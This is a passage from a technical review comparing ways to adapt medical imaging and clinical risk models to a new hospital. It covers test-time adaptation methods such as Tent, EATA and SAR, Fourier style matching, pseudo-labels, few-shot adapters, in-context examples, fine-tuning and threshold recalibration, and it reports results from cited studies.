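where θ_i is one of these parameters and ω_i measures how much the original predictions depend on it. The penalty prevented the collapse in the long stream, and on the severe mixture EATA reached 26.6%. Computing ω takes a few hundred unlabelled images that resemble the source data. A hospital has none to begin with, so either the developer must supply them or the hospital must pick out local images that look sufficiently similar.

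EATA's entropy filter helps less with the central weakness than it may seem, because it removes hesitant mistakes and gives confident ones more influence. For two classes, the entropy threshold is 0.28, so EATA would discard a prediction made with a probability of 0.70 (entropy 0.61) and learn from one made with a probability of 0.95 (entropy 0.20).

In SAR, a later method from Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, the researchers studied how the collapse happens. Some images call for very large changes to the parameters, and soon afterwards the model gives every image the same label. SAR filters by entropy, as EATA does, and then minimizes the worst entropy within a small distance ρ of the current parameters:

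$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} E(x;\theta+\epsilon)$$

This favours parameter settings where a small change makes little difference, so that one misleading image cannot make the model much worse. SAR also restores the original parameters whenever the running average of the entropy, which Tent minimises, falls below a set minimum. Very low entropy is a warning sign because a collapsed model is extremely confident.

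### Networks without batch normalization

Resetting batch statistics does nothing to a network without batch-normalization layers. Vision transformers, the basis of many recent medical models, use layer normalization, which computes the mean and standard deviation afresh from each image. Group and instance normalization also compute them from each image. These networks store no source averages for the hospital to replace, but they already have some of the benefit of a reset. In Schneider and colleagues' tests, ResNet-50's error score was 76.7 with batch normalization, 72.4 with group normalization, and 62.2 with batch normalization and a reset.

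The entropy half of Tent still works on such networks, since their normalization layers also have a scale and shift to adjust. Niu and colleagues showed them damaged photographs sorted by class, the most lopsided mix possible:

| Network | Unadapted accuracy | Tent | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalization | 18.0% | 2.1% | not reported |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | 30.6% | 22.0% | 37.2% |
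| Vision transformer, layer normalization | 29.9% | 47.3% | 58.0% |

On the transformer, Tent improved results substantially on average but still failed on several types of damage. A hospital therefore has to find out which normalization layers its model contains before trying any of these methods. It also needs access to the model's weights, which Fang and colleagues call white-box access. With black-box access, the vendor offers only an online service that returns predictions.

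### Changing the image instead of the model

A hospital can also leave the model alone and make its images look more like the source's. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. The slowest waves, the low frequencies, carry gradual changes in brightness across the picture, and the fast ones carry edges and fine texture. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. Yang and Soatto (2020), in *FDA*, observed that the low-frequency amplitudes can change a great deal without affecting what a person recognises in the picture. They therefore swap these amplitudes between two images and keep the phase. To give a target image x_t the look of a source image x_s, the formula is

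$$x_{t\to s}=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(M\,A(x_s)+(1-M)\,A(x_t),\ P(x_t)\big)$$

where A is amplitude, P is phase, the mask M is 1 for the lowest frequencies and 0 elsewhere, and 𝓕⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. A larger mask makes the styles more alike but leaves visible artefacts.

Yang and Soatto gave source images the target's look and trained a new network on them, which requires the source data. *Feather-Light Fourier Domain Adaptation in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2022) instead gives target images the source's look, as in the formula, and uses one fixed model for every target. The method can be used with a black-box model because it changes only the input. But it takes its amplitudes from the source scans most similar to the new one, so the developer would have to send a small library of patients' scans along with the model.

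Two other methods learn the low-frequency change instead of copying it. *Each Test Image Deserves A Specific Prompt* (2023) finds a separate correction for each image by matching the features' statistics to those stored in the batch-normalization layers. It needs no source scans but again depends on these layers. In *FVP*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) learn a single correction for all of a hospital's images from the model's own most reliable predictions. They designed it for a frozen model because, they argue, software security or regulators may prevent a hospital from changing the weights.

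All these methods assume that the low frequencies hold little besides the scanner's style, which is doubtful for some diseases. A faint haze across one lung is a gradual change in brightness, so swapping the low frequencies could weaken it or add one. Matching the style also doesn't help when the anatomy differs. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, cite an analysis of software that separates brain from skull on MRI, in which changing the images' appearance was not enough to adapt the software from adults to newborns.

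### Pseudo-labels and anatomy

Another way to do without a radiologist's labels is to treat the model's confident predictions as if they were correct and train on them. These are pseudo-labels. A program keeps, say, every pixel to which the model gives a probability above 0.9, records the favoured answer as the label, and minimizes

$$-\sum_i T_i \log p_{i,\hat y_i}$$

where T_i is 1 for a pixel it has kept and 0 for the rest, and ŷ_i is the recorded answer. A confident mistake passes this test as easily as it passes EATA's.

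Pseudo-labels do have one advantage over plain entropy, because they can come from a source other than the prediction being improved. In Yang and Soatto's tests on street scenes, retraining a network on its own confident predictions improved its score by only 0.9%. Averaging the predictions of three networks, each trained with a different mask size, improved on the best single network by 3.9% before any retraining. Averaging can cancel some of the mistakes that the networks don't share.

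*Memory-Supported Synergistic Adaptation for Training-Free Test-Time Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) also uses other models. One matches a text prompt to part of the image, and another, SAM, outlines that part. The program stores the cases that seem reliable and compares later images with them. This lets it learn from a stream of images without updating any weights, so the parameters don't drift.

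Anatomy offers a check from outside the models altogether. Suppose a heart chamber normally covers between a and b pixels of a slice, and let S be the sum of the predicted probabilities, which is the area the model expects. One simple penalty is

$$\max(0,\,a-S)^2+\max(0,\,S-b)^2$$

If the normal range is 800 to 1,200 pixels and the model finds 300, the penalty pushes the predicted area up, however confident the model was. This is the only mechanism here that can directly counter a confident mistake. The hospital still needs a way to get the range. *Memory Consistent Unsupervised Off-the-Shelf Model Adaptation for Source-Relaxed Medical Image Segmentation* (2022) describes a 2020 method in which the source site trains a second model to predict what share of the pixels each structure should cover.

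A size penalty does not indicate which pixels to add, and it does not penalise an outline of the right size around the wrong structure. Yu and colleagues compared twenty methods on seven kinds of image and found no approach that was best on all of them. They also note that fixed limits on area or perimeter fit individual patients poorly. For example, a doctor may be looking for an enlarged heart, and tumours have no normal size.

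### Two recent methods

Joshi and colleagues avoid shape limits for this reason. Their method, MuVi, adapts to one breast MRI scan at a time. The model outlines the tumour from above, from the front and from the side. MuVi keeps the pixels that reach about 92% certainty in the sharpest view and 97% in the other two, and combines them into one pseudo-label. It then trains the model for one pass on patches of the scan to make the three outlines match the pseudo-label and one another. MuVi leaves the stored batch statistics unchanged and resets the model to its original state before the next patient.

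The researchers trained the model on scans from Duke University and tested it on 30 patients from each of two other US collections. On the first, TCGA-BRCA, MuVi raised the Dice score from 0.625 to 0.681, above the 0.665 of a model trained on labelled scans from that collection. Tent scored 0.519, worse than no adaptation. Resetting the statistics alone gave the same score as Tent to four decimal places, which implies that the noisy statistics, not the entropy step, caused nearly all of the drop. On the second collection, ISPY1, MuVi made almost no difference (0.6586 before and 0.6588 after). A gain of about four points appeared there only when the researchers rebuilt the network with instance normalization.

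The comparison puts Tent at a disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues designed it for batches of images, and gives little evidence of how Tent would perform on a few dozen patients at once. It also omits methods that rely on typical shapes or on stored examples of each class, and it tests MuVi against only one other method on the network with instance normalization. With 30 patients and scores that vary widely between them, an improvement of 0.056 is promising but uncertain. A simpler change, training the original model on cube-shaped patches instead of elongated ones, had a larger effect on ISPY1, raising the Dice score from 0.543 to 0.659 before any adaptation.

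*HEAL* (Shi, Li and Qi, 2025) keeps the model's weights fixed and replaces the image. The source site trains both a segmentation model and a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. At the target site, the segmentation model outlines the new scan, and HEAL removes pixels with high uncertainty from the outline. The diffusion model then generates six source-style images to fit the cleaned outline. HEAL picks the image whose edges agree best with that outline, and the segmentation model outlines it. For brain tumours, which have several parts, the final segmentation takes the smallest part from the cleaned outline and the others from the outline of the generated image.

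| Source → target | Unadapted Dice | HEAL | Best of four rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI, T1 → T1 with contrast | 0.589 | 0.773 | 0.646 |
| Brain MRI, T2 → FLAIR | 0.604 | 0.735 | 0.525 |
| Bowel polyps, Kvasir → CVC | 0.651 | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| Bowel polyps, CVC → Kvasir | 0.602 | 0.665 | 0.689 |

The gains are large, but the brain tests measure adaptation between MRI scanner settings (T1, T2 and FLAIR), not adaptation to a new hospital. All the brain scans come from one collection in which every patient has each type, and Shi and colleagues do not say that they kept the source and target patients apart. The polyp tests move between separate collections, and HEAL ranked first in one direction and second in the other. HEAL was compared with four source-free methods from the research literature, but not with Tent or the plain statistics reset, so the results do not show whether it is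 worth the extra effort.

The extra computing time may be considerable. In Niu and colleagues' timings on 50,000 photographs, a diffusion-based method other than HEAL took 146,220 seconds and Tent took 110. The hospital also needs the developer to have trained the diffusion model. Because HEAL draws its new image from the first outline, a tumour that the model missed completely will probably be missing from the new image too. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that when the shift is very large, the first outlines may be poor and their errors carry through all the later steps.

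## The case for adapting on a handful of labelled cases

A label supplies the right answer from outside the model, so it can correct a confident mistake that most methods for unlabelled images would leave in place. Supporters of few-shot adaptation argue that even a few labels also provide information that no number of unlabelled images can, such as whether the local radiologists count a faint haze as pneumonia.

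Labels also show what the local diseases look like. *Few-Shot, Now for Real* (Silva-Rodríguez, Shakeri and colleagues, 2025) describes a practitioner who gathers 4, 8 or 16 examples of each condition and adapts the model to them. At five minutes a case, a radiologist can label 40 cases in an afternoon.

Researchers count labelled examples in shots (S), the number of examples per class. The label budget (K) is the total across all classes, so four shots for a chest X-ray task with 19 classes come to K = 76 images.

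### From prototypes to LoRA

The simplest methods require no further training. One averages the encoder's features for the labelled images in each class to get a prototype, then assigns a new image to the class with the most similar prototype. Another, the nearest-neighbour rule, takes a vote among the most similar labelled images, with each vote weighted by similarity. Suppose the three nearest wound photographs have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a nurse has labelled them burn, bruise and bruise. "Burn" gets 0.9/2.4, or 37.5% of the vote, and "bruise" gets 62.5%.

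A linear head is more flexible because it has a trainable weight for every feature and class. With 1,024 features, that makes 1,024 weights per class, far more than the number of labelled images. Many different settings of the weights will then fit 20 images perfectly, and most of them will do worse on the next patient. The usual remedy relies on the text prompts. In an image–text model, the encoded prompt for class c, written t_c, can already serve as a prototype. A constrained head starts from t_c and pays a penalty for moving away:

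$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\text{loss}_i+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_c \lVert w_c-t_c\rVert^2$$

Here w_c holds the weights for class c, and a larger λ gives the text more influence relative to the labels.

Other adapters blend text and examples differently. CLIP-Adapter trains a small extra layer after the encoder and mixes its output with the original features. Tip-Adapter stores the features of the labelled images and adds their votes to the text score:

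$$\text{score}_c=\frac{v\cdot t_c}{\tau}+\alpha\sum_{i\in c}e^{-\beta(1-v\cdot v_i)}$$

where v is the new image, v_i are the stored ones, τ is the model's temperature, and α and β set how much the votes count and how quickly they fade with distance. It needs no training, though a second version also trains the stored features. Prompt learning replaces the words of the prompt with trainable numbers.

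All these methods leave the encoder's weights alone. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the encoder, but only in a restricted way. A layer that turns 768 numbers into 768 others has a 768 by 768 matrix W, with 589,824 weights. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

At rank 8, B is 768 by 8 and A is 8 by 768, so the hospital trains 12,288 weights for this layer, about 2% of the full number.

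More flexible ways of adapting a model help only if there are enough labels. Martvel, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models*, adapted the same vision transformer to ten classes of wound photograph in three ways. With 1,219 labelled images, accuracy was 0.716 for a linear head, 0.788 for LoRA and 0.808 for full fine-tuning. With about 305, still much more than a handful, the three scores were 0.639, 0.648 and 0.642, differences smaller than the usual variation between samples. On breast ultrasound with one, four and eight shots, *Dual-Kernel Adapter* (2026) likewise found that a linear head and a standard adapter differed in accuracy by less than a percentage point. This may be because, as *TCLA* (2026) suggests, an adapter's trainable layers, and the weight that blends their output with the original features,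 can fail when there are extremely few samples to learn from.

A few labels may not beat a good text prompt. In *BiomedAP*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared methods on 11 collections of medical images, all with the same frozen model, BiomedCLIP. Without labels, accuracy averaged 42.1% with a single prompt per class and 56.0% with several combined. A linear head reached 51.8% with one labelled image per class, 54.5% with two, and 60.5% with four, when it overtook the combined prompts. *A Foundation Language-Image Model of the Retina (FLAIR)* (2023) describes the same pattern for eye photographs, where prompts written with expert knowledge usually beat adaptation on five or fewer labelled images per class.

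Tong and colleagues' own method did better with very few labels, reaching 63.6% with one labelled image per class. It trains the prompts but adds a penalty for moving away from two anchors, an expert's description of the class and the average features of its labelled images. This is the same idea as the constrained head, with the image average added.

### Giving the examples as input

In-context adaptation changes no weights. The hospital supplies its labelled examples with each new image, and a model trained to use examples infers the task from them. A clinician can then redefine the task by swapping the examples.

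Butoi, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2023), in *UniverSeg*, did this for outlines. They trained one network on many small segmentation tasks from a collection of 53 public datasets. In each training step, the network received an image and a set of other images with their outlines, and had to outline the same structure in the new image. At every level of the network, a layer combines the features u of the new image with the features v_i of each of the n examples, then averages the results:

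$$u'=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}A\big(\mathrm{Conv}(u\,\Vert\,v_i)\big)$$

Here ‖ denotes stacking the two sets of features, Conv is a layer of trained filters, and A is a simple non-linear function. Because the formula averages over the examples, their order doesn't matter and their number can vary.

On six datasets that the researchers had kept out of training, UniverSeg's mean Dice score was 0.718, while separate networks trained in the ordinary way for each task scored 0.844. UniverSeg's score rose from 0.537 with one example to 0.699 with 16. With few examples, it also varied a lot depending on which ones the researchers drew. The images were single slices, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, so these results are weak evidence of how well UniverSeg would outline a small tumour in a full scan.

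Later models handle whole volumes. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced Iris in *Show and Segment*. Iris condenses an example scan and its outline into a short code, which the hospital can store and reuse for every patient, whereas UniverSeg processes the examples again each time. On 12 datasets, Iris had a mean Dice score of 0.845, compared with 0.832 for networks trained separately on each dataset and 0.587 for UniverSeg. But Iris had trained on other scans from those same 12 datasets, so the comparison doesn't test Iris on data from a new hospital. Gao and colleagues report that Iris generalised better than its competitors on seven datasets outside its training.

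Outlining a structure in even one volume can take a specialist a long time. *Efficient Universal Models for Medical Image Segmentation via Weakly Supervised In-Context Learning* (2025) therefore proposes a model whose examples need only a box or a few points around the structure. This saves labour, but a box gives less information than a full outline about where local radiologists draw the edge of a tumour, which is part of what the labels are meant to provide.

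General multimodal models, which accept both text and pictures, can also take labelled examples in the prompt. In *In-Context Learning for Data-Efficient Diabetic Retinopathy Detection via Multimodal Foundation Models*, Ayhan, Ong and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro photographs from an eye clinic in India and asked whether each showed diabetic damage. Its accuracy was 0.754 with a detailed prompt and no examples, and 0.841 with ten examples of each class. The second figure is about the same as the 0.849 of RETFound, a specialised retina model that the team fine-tuned on the same collection. Gemini's stated confidence was less reliable than RETFound's, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.129 compared with 0.081.

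The method used more labels than the 20 examples in each prompt, because the program chose those examples by searching the rest of the collection, roughly 460 labelled images, for the ten in each class most similar to the new photograph. When it picked examples at random, the results were almost never competitive with RETFound.

Martvel and colleagues found that selecting the examples made a larger difference for wounds. The best of their eleven small models, Qwen 3.5 27B, had an accuracy of 0.580 with no examples, 0.636 with ten random ones and 0.860 with the ten most similar of 1,219 labelled photographs. A vote among the most similar images, without any language model, scored 0.708, so retrieval explains much of the gain. When the pool was cut to 305 photographs and the selection rule also favoured variety among the examples, the same model reached 0.781, compared with 0.666 for the best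 conventionally trained network. These models ran on a laptop, so the photographs need not leave the hospital. However, the team split the photographs at random, apparently without grouping them by patient. If the collection includes several pictures of one wound, the search could sometimes have retrieved a labelled picture of the same wound the model was being tested on.

The strongest results for in-context adaptation therefore come from using hundreds of labels, although each prompt shows only a few. *Synergizing Discriminative Exemplars and Self-Refined Experience for MLLM-based In-Context Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested another Qwen model on 12 collections of small images. With five random examples, the model's average accuracy was about 41%, slightly lower than with none. The full method raised it to 86.3%, but selected its examples using the complete labelled training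 sets. It added almost nothing on chest X-rays, where each image can have any combination of 14 findings and five examples cannot cover the combinations.

A few examples carefully chosen by a clinician might substitute for a large pool of labelled cases. For *SMMILE*, Rieff, Varma and colleagues (2025) asked 11 medical experts to write 111 problems with examples designed to teach the task. Across 15 models, the examples raised the share of correct answers by 8 percentage points on average. GPT-4o improved from 33% to 50%, but LLaVA-Med, a medical model, fell from 22% to 10%. Adding one irrelevant example reduced performance by up to 9.5%, and results improved when the most relevant example came last. Those models are now old, and *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, reads radiology images better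 than its predecessors, though GPT-5.1 still did not benefit significantly from seeing the images. That study did not test whether the newer models learn better from examples.

### Unequal samples and missing diseases

Benchmarks for few-shot adapters usually assume that each class has the same number of labelled examples and that a second labelled set, the validation set, is available for choosing settings such as the learning rate. In a real hospital sample, common conditions dominate and rare ones may be absent. A validation set as large as the training sample doubles the number of cases the hospital must label.

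Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues tested adaptation without these assumptions. They used three models, one each for tissue slides, retinal photographs and chest X-rays, and adapted each to three datasets. They drew the labelled images in three ways. The standard way takes S images of every class. The realistic way draws the same total at random according to how common each class is in the dataset, so some classes may have no examples. The relaxed way also gives classes unequal numbers of images but guarantees at least one per class. No adapter had a validation set, and each used the same settings for all datasets.

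The measure was balanced accuracy, which is accuracy averaged across classes, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. The table gives averages over 20 random samples with S = 4. CrossModal uses the text prompts as extra labelled examples, CLAP penalises movement away from the prompts, and LP++ adds text scores to a linear head's scores.

| Method | Standard | Relaxed | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
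| No adaptation | 50.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Linear head, started from text | 59.0 | 55.3 | 54.4 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 60.2 | 57.2 | 56.2 |
| Tip-Adapter | 60.8 | 37.4 | 37.7 |
| Tip-Adapter, trained version | 63.1 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| CrossModal | 59.1 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| CLAP | 57.8 | 56.2 | 55.5 |
| LP++ | 58.0 | 56.1 | 53.9 |
| SS-Text+ | 63.0 | 61.1 | 60.2 |

An eighth existing adapter, TaskRes, had the same scores as the linear head. Most of the existing methods lost between two and five points under realistic sampling and stayed ahead of the unadapted model. Tip-Adapter lost 23 points, and its trained version, the best method under standard sampling, lost 13. Results were worse than these averages for retinal photographs, where the unadapted model scored 56.8 and seven of the eight existing adapters scored lower.

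Tip-Adapter may have done so badly because its formula adds up votes without correcting for the number of examples in each class. With α and β both set to 1, as in this test, 12 examples of a common condition, each with a similarity of 0.5, contribute a total of 7.3, while a single example of a rare disease with a similarity of 0.9 contributes 0.9. Tuning α and β might reduce this imbalance, but a hospital would need more labelled images to do it. In a separate experiment with the linear head, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues found that extra labelled images helped more as training data than as a validation set.

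SS-Text+, the method they propose, avoids gradual training altogether. The ordinary loss has one part that pulls each class's weights towards its own labelled images and another that pushes them away from images in general. An earlier version of the method, from *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025), drops the second part, which leaves a problem with an exact solution. There is then no learning rate or number of training steps to choose. SS-Text+ also sets λ separately for each class, according to how many examples it has. If n_c of the K labelled images belong to class c, the weights are

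$$w_c=t_c+\frac{n_c}{K}\sum_{i\in c}v_i$$

Each example's features are weighted by its condition's share of the labelled images. If four of 20 labelled images show a condition, each gets a weight of 4/20, so together they have a weight of 0.8, against 1 for the text prompt. A condition with one example gets a weight of only 0.05 for that example, and a condition with none keeps its text prompt unchanged. A final step, meant to keep the prototypes of different classes apart, added 0.7 points at 16 shots.

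Under realistic sampling, SS-Text+ scored 60.2, 5.8 points above the linear head and 4.0 above the best existing adapter. That was also slightly higher than the linear head's score with equal samples. SS-Text+ still lost 2.8 points when the samples became unequal, and the same researchers designed both the method and the test. The failure of the popular adapters may be the most useful result for a hospital, since it applies whether or not the hospital adopts SS-Text+.

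Unlabelled images can make up part of the remaining loss. In *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu add 24 unlabelled images per class and assign them provisional labels. The method keeps the class proportions of these labels the same as in the labelled sample, except that it reserves a small share for any class missing from that sample. Across 12 datasets, this improved balanced accuracy by 10.9 points with one labelled image per class and by 0.3 points with 16. With the unlabelled images, one labelled image per class worked about as well as four without them.

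In a few tasks, including one on retinal photographs from Brazil, every few-shot method did poorly. The researchers traced this to the encoder, whose features for different classes overlapped heavily in these tasks. Zero-shot accuracy was exceptionally high in some of them, so a hospital that labelled cases could end up with a worse model than if it had labelled none.

### Finding the rare cases

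Rare diseases are where supporters expect local labels to matter most, because broad pretraining is likely to have covered them least. They are also the hardest to label by sampling. If a share p of patients has the disease, the chance that 20 randomly chosen patients include no case is

$$(1-p)^{20}$$

A random sample of 20 patients has a 36% chance of containing no case of a disease that affects 5% of patients. The chance rises to 67% if the disease affects 2% of patients and 82% if it affects 1%. At 2%, a hospital would have to label 149 patients to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, and 200 to expect four. If the sample contains none, SS-Text+ falls back on the text prompt, so the labelling adds no example of the disease it was meant to cover.

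A hospital can instead search its pathology reports or diagnosis codes for positive cases. This makes a handful of labels feasible again, but the sample no longer reflects how common the disease is. A head trained on ten positive and ten negative cases will tend to score patients too high where only one in 50 has the disease, and the hospital will have to choose the alarm threshold separately. The search also misses undiagnosed cases, so the positives it finds may be the more obvious ones.

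In *Boosting Pathology Foundation Models via Few-shot Prompt-tuning for Rare Cancer Subtyping*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested what a model can learn once a few labelled cases have been found. They collected 2,910 tissue slides covering 56 subtypes of rare cancer and trained on 1, 5 or 10 slides per subtype. Their method, PathPT, divides each slide into small tiles and uses a pretrained model with text prompts to predict what each tile shows. It keeps only the tiles predicted to be normal tissue or the subtype that the pathologist recorded for the whole slide. This removes tiles predicted to show the wrong cancer and still yields many training tiles from one label.

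On 30 subtypes of brain tumour, PathPT reached a balanced accuracy of 0.679 using the strongest pretrained model and ten slides per subtype, compared with 0.408 zero-shot. This is good evidence that a few labels help with rare diseases, although ten slides for each of 30 subtypes make K = 300. With weaker pretrained models, PathPT did worse on these tumours than methods that did not use text, probably because the guesses for the tiles were poor.

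The children's cancer slides came from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. Even there, one liver cancer subtype had only 10 slides and one brain tumour subtype had 11. After the researchers set some slides aside for testing, several subtypes had at most five left for training, so the ten-slide samples repeated slides for those subtypes. The best balanced accuracy rose from 0.442 with one slide per subtype to 0.543 with five, but only to 0.551 with ten.

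## The case for fine-tuning on a larger local dataset

Xinhua Hospital had few slides because the cancers were rare. For common conditions, a hospital may already hold hundreds or thousands of cases, and many of the records contain a usable label, such as a discharge diagnosis, a laboratory result or a radiologist's report. Supporters of local fine-tuning argue that a model should learn from all of these cases rather than just 20. They also expect local training to stay useful however broad a model's original training was, because hospitals differ in the patients they admit, the tests they order and what their staff write down.

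Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, take this view furthest. They think a prediction model reflects how physicians work at one hospital, so they expect it to do worse anywhere else. At each of three German hospitals, they trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury on records going back to 2004 or 2009, then ran them in daily care in the first half of 2021. AUROC at discharge averaged 0.942. When they fed the same live data to the models from the other two hospitals, the average fell to 0.863, with a drop of 0.205 in the worst pairing.

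Most of these researchers worked for Dedalus, the company behind the software. They also compared a local model with one from a single other hospital, which is a weaker baseline than a broadly trained model. Because the correct answers were discharge codes, a local model may have gained some of its advantage by learning how its own hospital assigns codes.

### Which weights move, and how far

Training changes each weight w in small steps:

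$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is how steeply the loss rises as the weight w increases, and η is the learning rate. If a weight is 0.8 and the slope is 2, a learning rate of 0.0001 moves the weight to 0.7998. Most programs rescale the slope first, but η still controls the size of the step.

Fine-tuning starts from the source model's weights instead of the random weights used when training from scratch. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Partial fine-tuning freezes some layers, usually the early ones, which respond to edges and textures that look much the same everywhere. LoRA is another way to limit how much fine-tuning changes the model.

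Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) describe a complete fine-tuning procedure in *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning*. Their network grades arthritis on knee X-rays from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). They trained it on a US collection and then fine-tuned it at a hospital in Guangzhou, China.

| Setting | Original training | Fine-tuning in Guangzhou |
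|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | encoders trained on ordinary photographs | the finished knee model |
| Training images | 5,782 | 1,606 |
| Learning rate, encoders | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Learning rate, heads | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |
| Maximum passes through the images | 60 | 15 |
| Passes without improvement before stopping | 12 | 5 |

The researchers updated every layer, so this was full fine-tuning, although they call it "selective". The low learning rates keep the network close to what it had already learned, and the heads change faster than the encoders. After each pass, the program measured the network's agreement with the graders on 344 held-out validation images. It stopped after five passes without improvement, to keep the network from memorising its training images. The team kept another 345 images for the final test. In all, the hospital needed 2,295 labelled knees, each from a different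 patient.

Fine-tuning an existing model should take fewer labels than training one from scratch. *Deep learning for freezing of gait assessment using inertial measurement units* tested this with wearable sensors that detect when a patient's walking suddenly freezes. Across six outside groups of patients, the benefit of fine-tuning levelled off after about 50 minutes of labelled recordings, when agreement with experts on the share of time spent frozen was 0.732, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Models trained from scratch levelled off after 90 minutes, at 0.708. The gap was wider for the number of freezing episodes, where fine-tuned models scored 0.623 and models trained from scratch needed 270 minutes to reach 0.528. Results varied a lot between the six groups, so the saving in labels is better established than the difference in final scores.

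### Changing only the threshold

The easiest local change is to adjust the score at which the hospital acts, without changing the model's weights. A hospital can do this even if it has access only to the model's scores.

Suppose four sick patients score 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and four healthy ones score 0.5, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.55, the model flags two of the sick patients and none of the healthy ones, so sensitivity is 50% and specificity is 100%. With a threshold of 0.25, it flags all four sick patients and two healthy ones, so sensitivity is 100% and specificity is 50%. Changing the threshold doesn't change the scores, so AUROC stays at 0.81, the share of sick-healthy pairs (13 of 16) in which the sick patient scores higher.

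To aim for a sensitivity of 85%, the hospital takes local patients who have the disease and picks the highest threshold that flags at least 85% of them. With n such patients, the standard error of the sensitivity is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times 0.15}{n}}$$

or 8 percentage points for 20 patients and 1.7 points for 439.

A hospital can correct a model that returns a measurement by adding a constant, much as it would adjust a threshold. In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026) applied a model trained on Dutch hospital ultrasound to images from a $1,350 handheld probe at a US clinic. Ten patients had a sonographer's measurement on the same image, and the model's measurement was smaller in all ten, by 8.12 mm on average. Adding a constant, estimated for each patient from the other patients, cut the average difference to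 3.49 mm. This correction did not bring the model closer to measurements of the same fetuses on hospital equipment.

Fine-tuning on up to 27 handheld images did not significantly improve on the unchanged model. However, the team judged it against other reference measurements and, with 18 test patients, could have missed a gain of less than about 3 mm.

Adjusting a constant or a threshold cannot fix a model that ranks cases poorly. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* describes a model that reads eye photographs. On an outside collection, its AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.795 and its sensitivity for disease that needs referral fell from 92.7% to 35.0%. Recalibrating its outputs on labelled images from that collection raised its agreement with the graders from 0.455 to 0.583, still far below the 0.873 it reached on its original collection.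 A new threshold may be enough if the model's AUROC is still high on a hospital's own cases, but if the AUROC has dropped, the hospital probably has to change the model's weights.

### Three options at four NHS trusts

The clearest direct comparison of these options uses health records, not images. In *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) trained small neural networks to recognise COVID-19 in emergency patients from five vital signs and 20 blood results. They trained one network at each of four NHS trusts (groups of English hospitals) in Oxford, Portsmouth, Birmingham and Bedfordshire, then tested each one at the other three.

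In the first test, they used the network as it came, with its original threshold. In the second, they reset the threshold on local patients, aiming for a sensitivity of 0.85. In the third, they fine-tuned all the weights on a random half of the trust's training data, with a learning rate of 0.0001, and then reset the threshold in the same way. That half was roughly 11,400 patients in Portsmouth, 3,100 in Birmingham and 350 in Bedfordshire. The table shows the average for the three incoming networks at each trust.

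| Trust | AUROC, unchanged or new threshold | AUROC, fine-tuned | Sensitivity, unchanged | Sensitivity, new threshold | Sensitivity, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.757 | 0.804 | 0.814 |
| Portsmouth | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.672 | 0.792 | 0.801 |
| Birmingham | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.710 | 0.883 | 0.861 |
| Bedfordshire | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.862 |

At Portsmouth, fine-tuning raised sensitivity by 0.129, and the new threshold alone raised it by 0.120, or 93% as much. At Oxford, the threshold alone achieved 82% of the gain from fine-tuning. At Birmingham, it did better than fine-tuning, and at Bedfordshire, neither changed average sensitivity.

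These percentages understate the benefit of fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues aimed for the same sensitivity with and without it, so the two results were bound to be close. The benefit of the new weights shows in how well the model ranks patients, measured by AUROC, which rose by 0.007 to 0.020. A rise of 0.020 means that the model correctly ranks two more of every 100 pairs made up of one patient with COVID-19 and one without, which generally allows fewer false alarms at the same sensitivity. The improvement is real but small, and at Bedfordshire, where only 29 test patients had COVID-19, it is very uncertain. A hospital worried mainly about missed cases could have had nearly all of the gain in sensitivity by changing only the decision threshold, but it would have had more false alarms.

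Even the "unchanged" networks had some local adjustment. Yang and colleagues assumed that a trust would not have the source's statistics, so they rescaled each variable by the target trust's own mean and standard deviation and filled in missing values with its medians. This resembles resetting the normalization statistics of an image network. It needs no labels, and it may have improved the unchanged networks' results.

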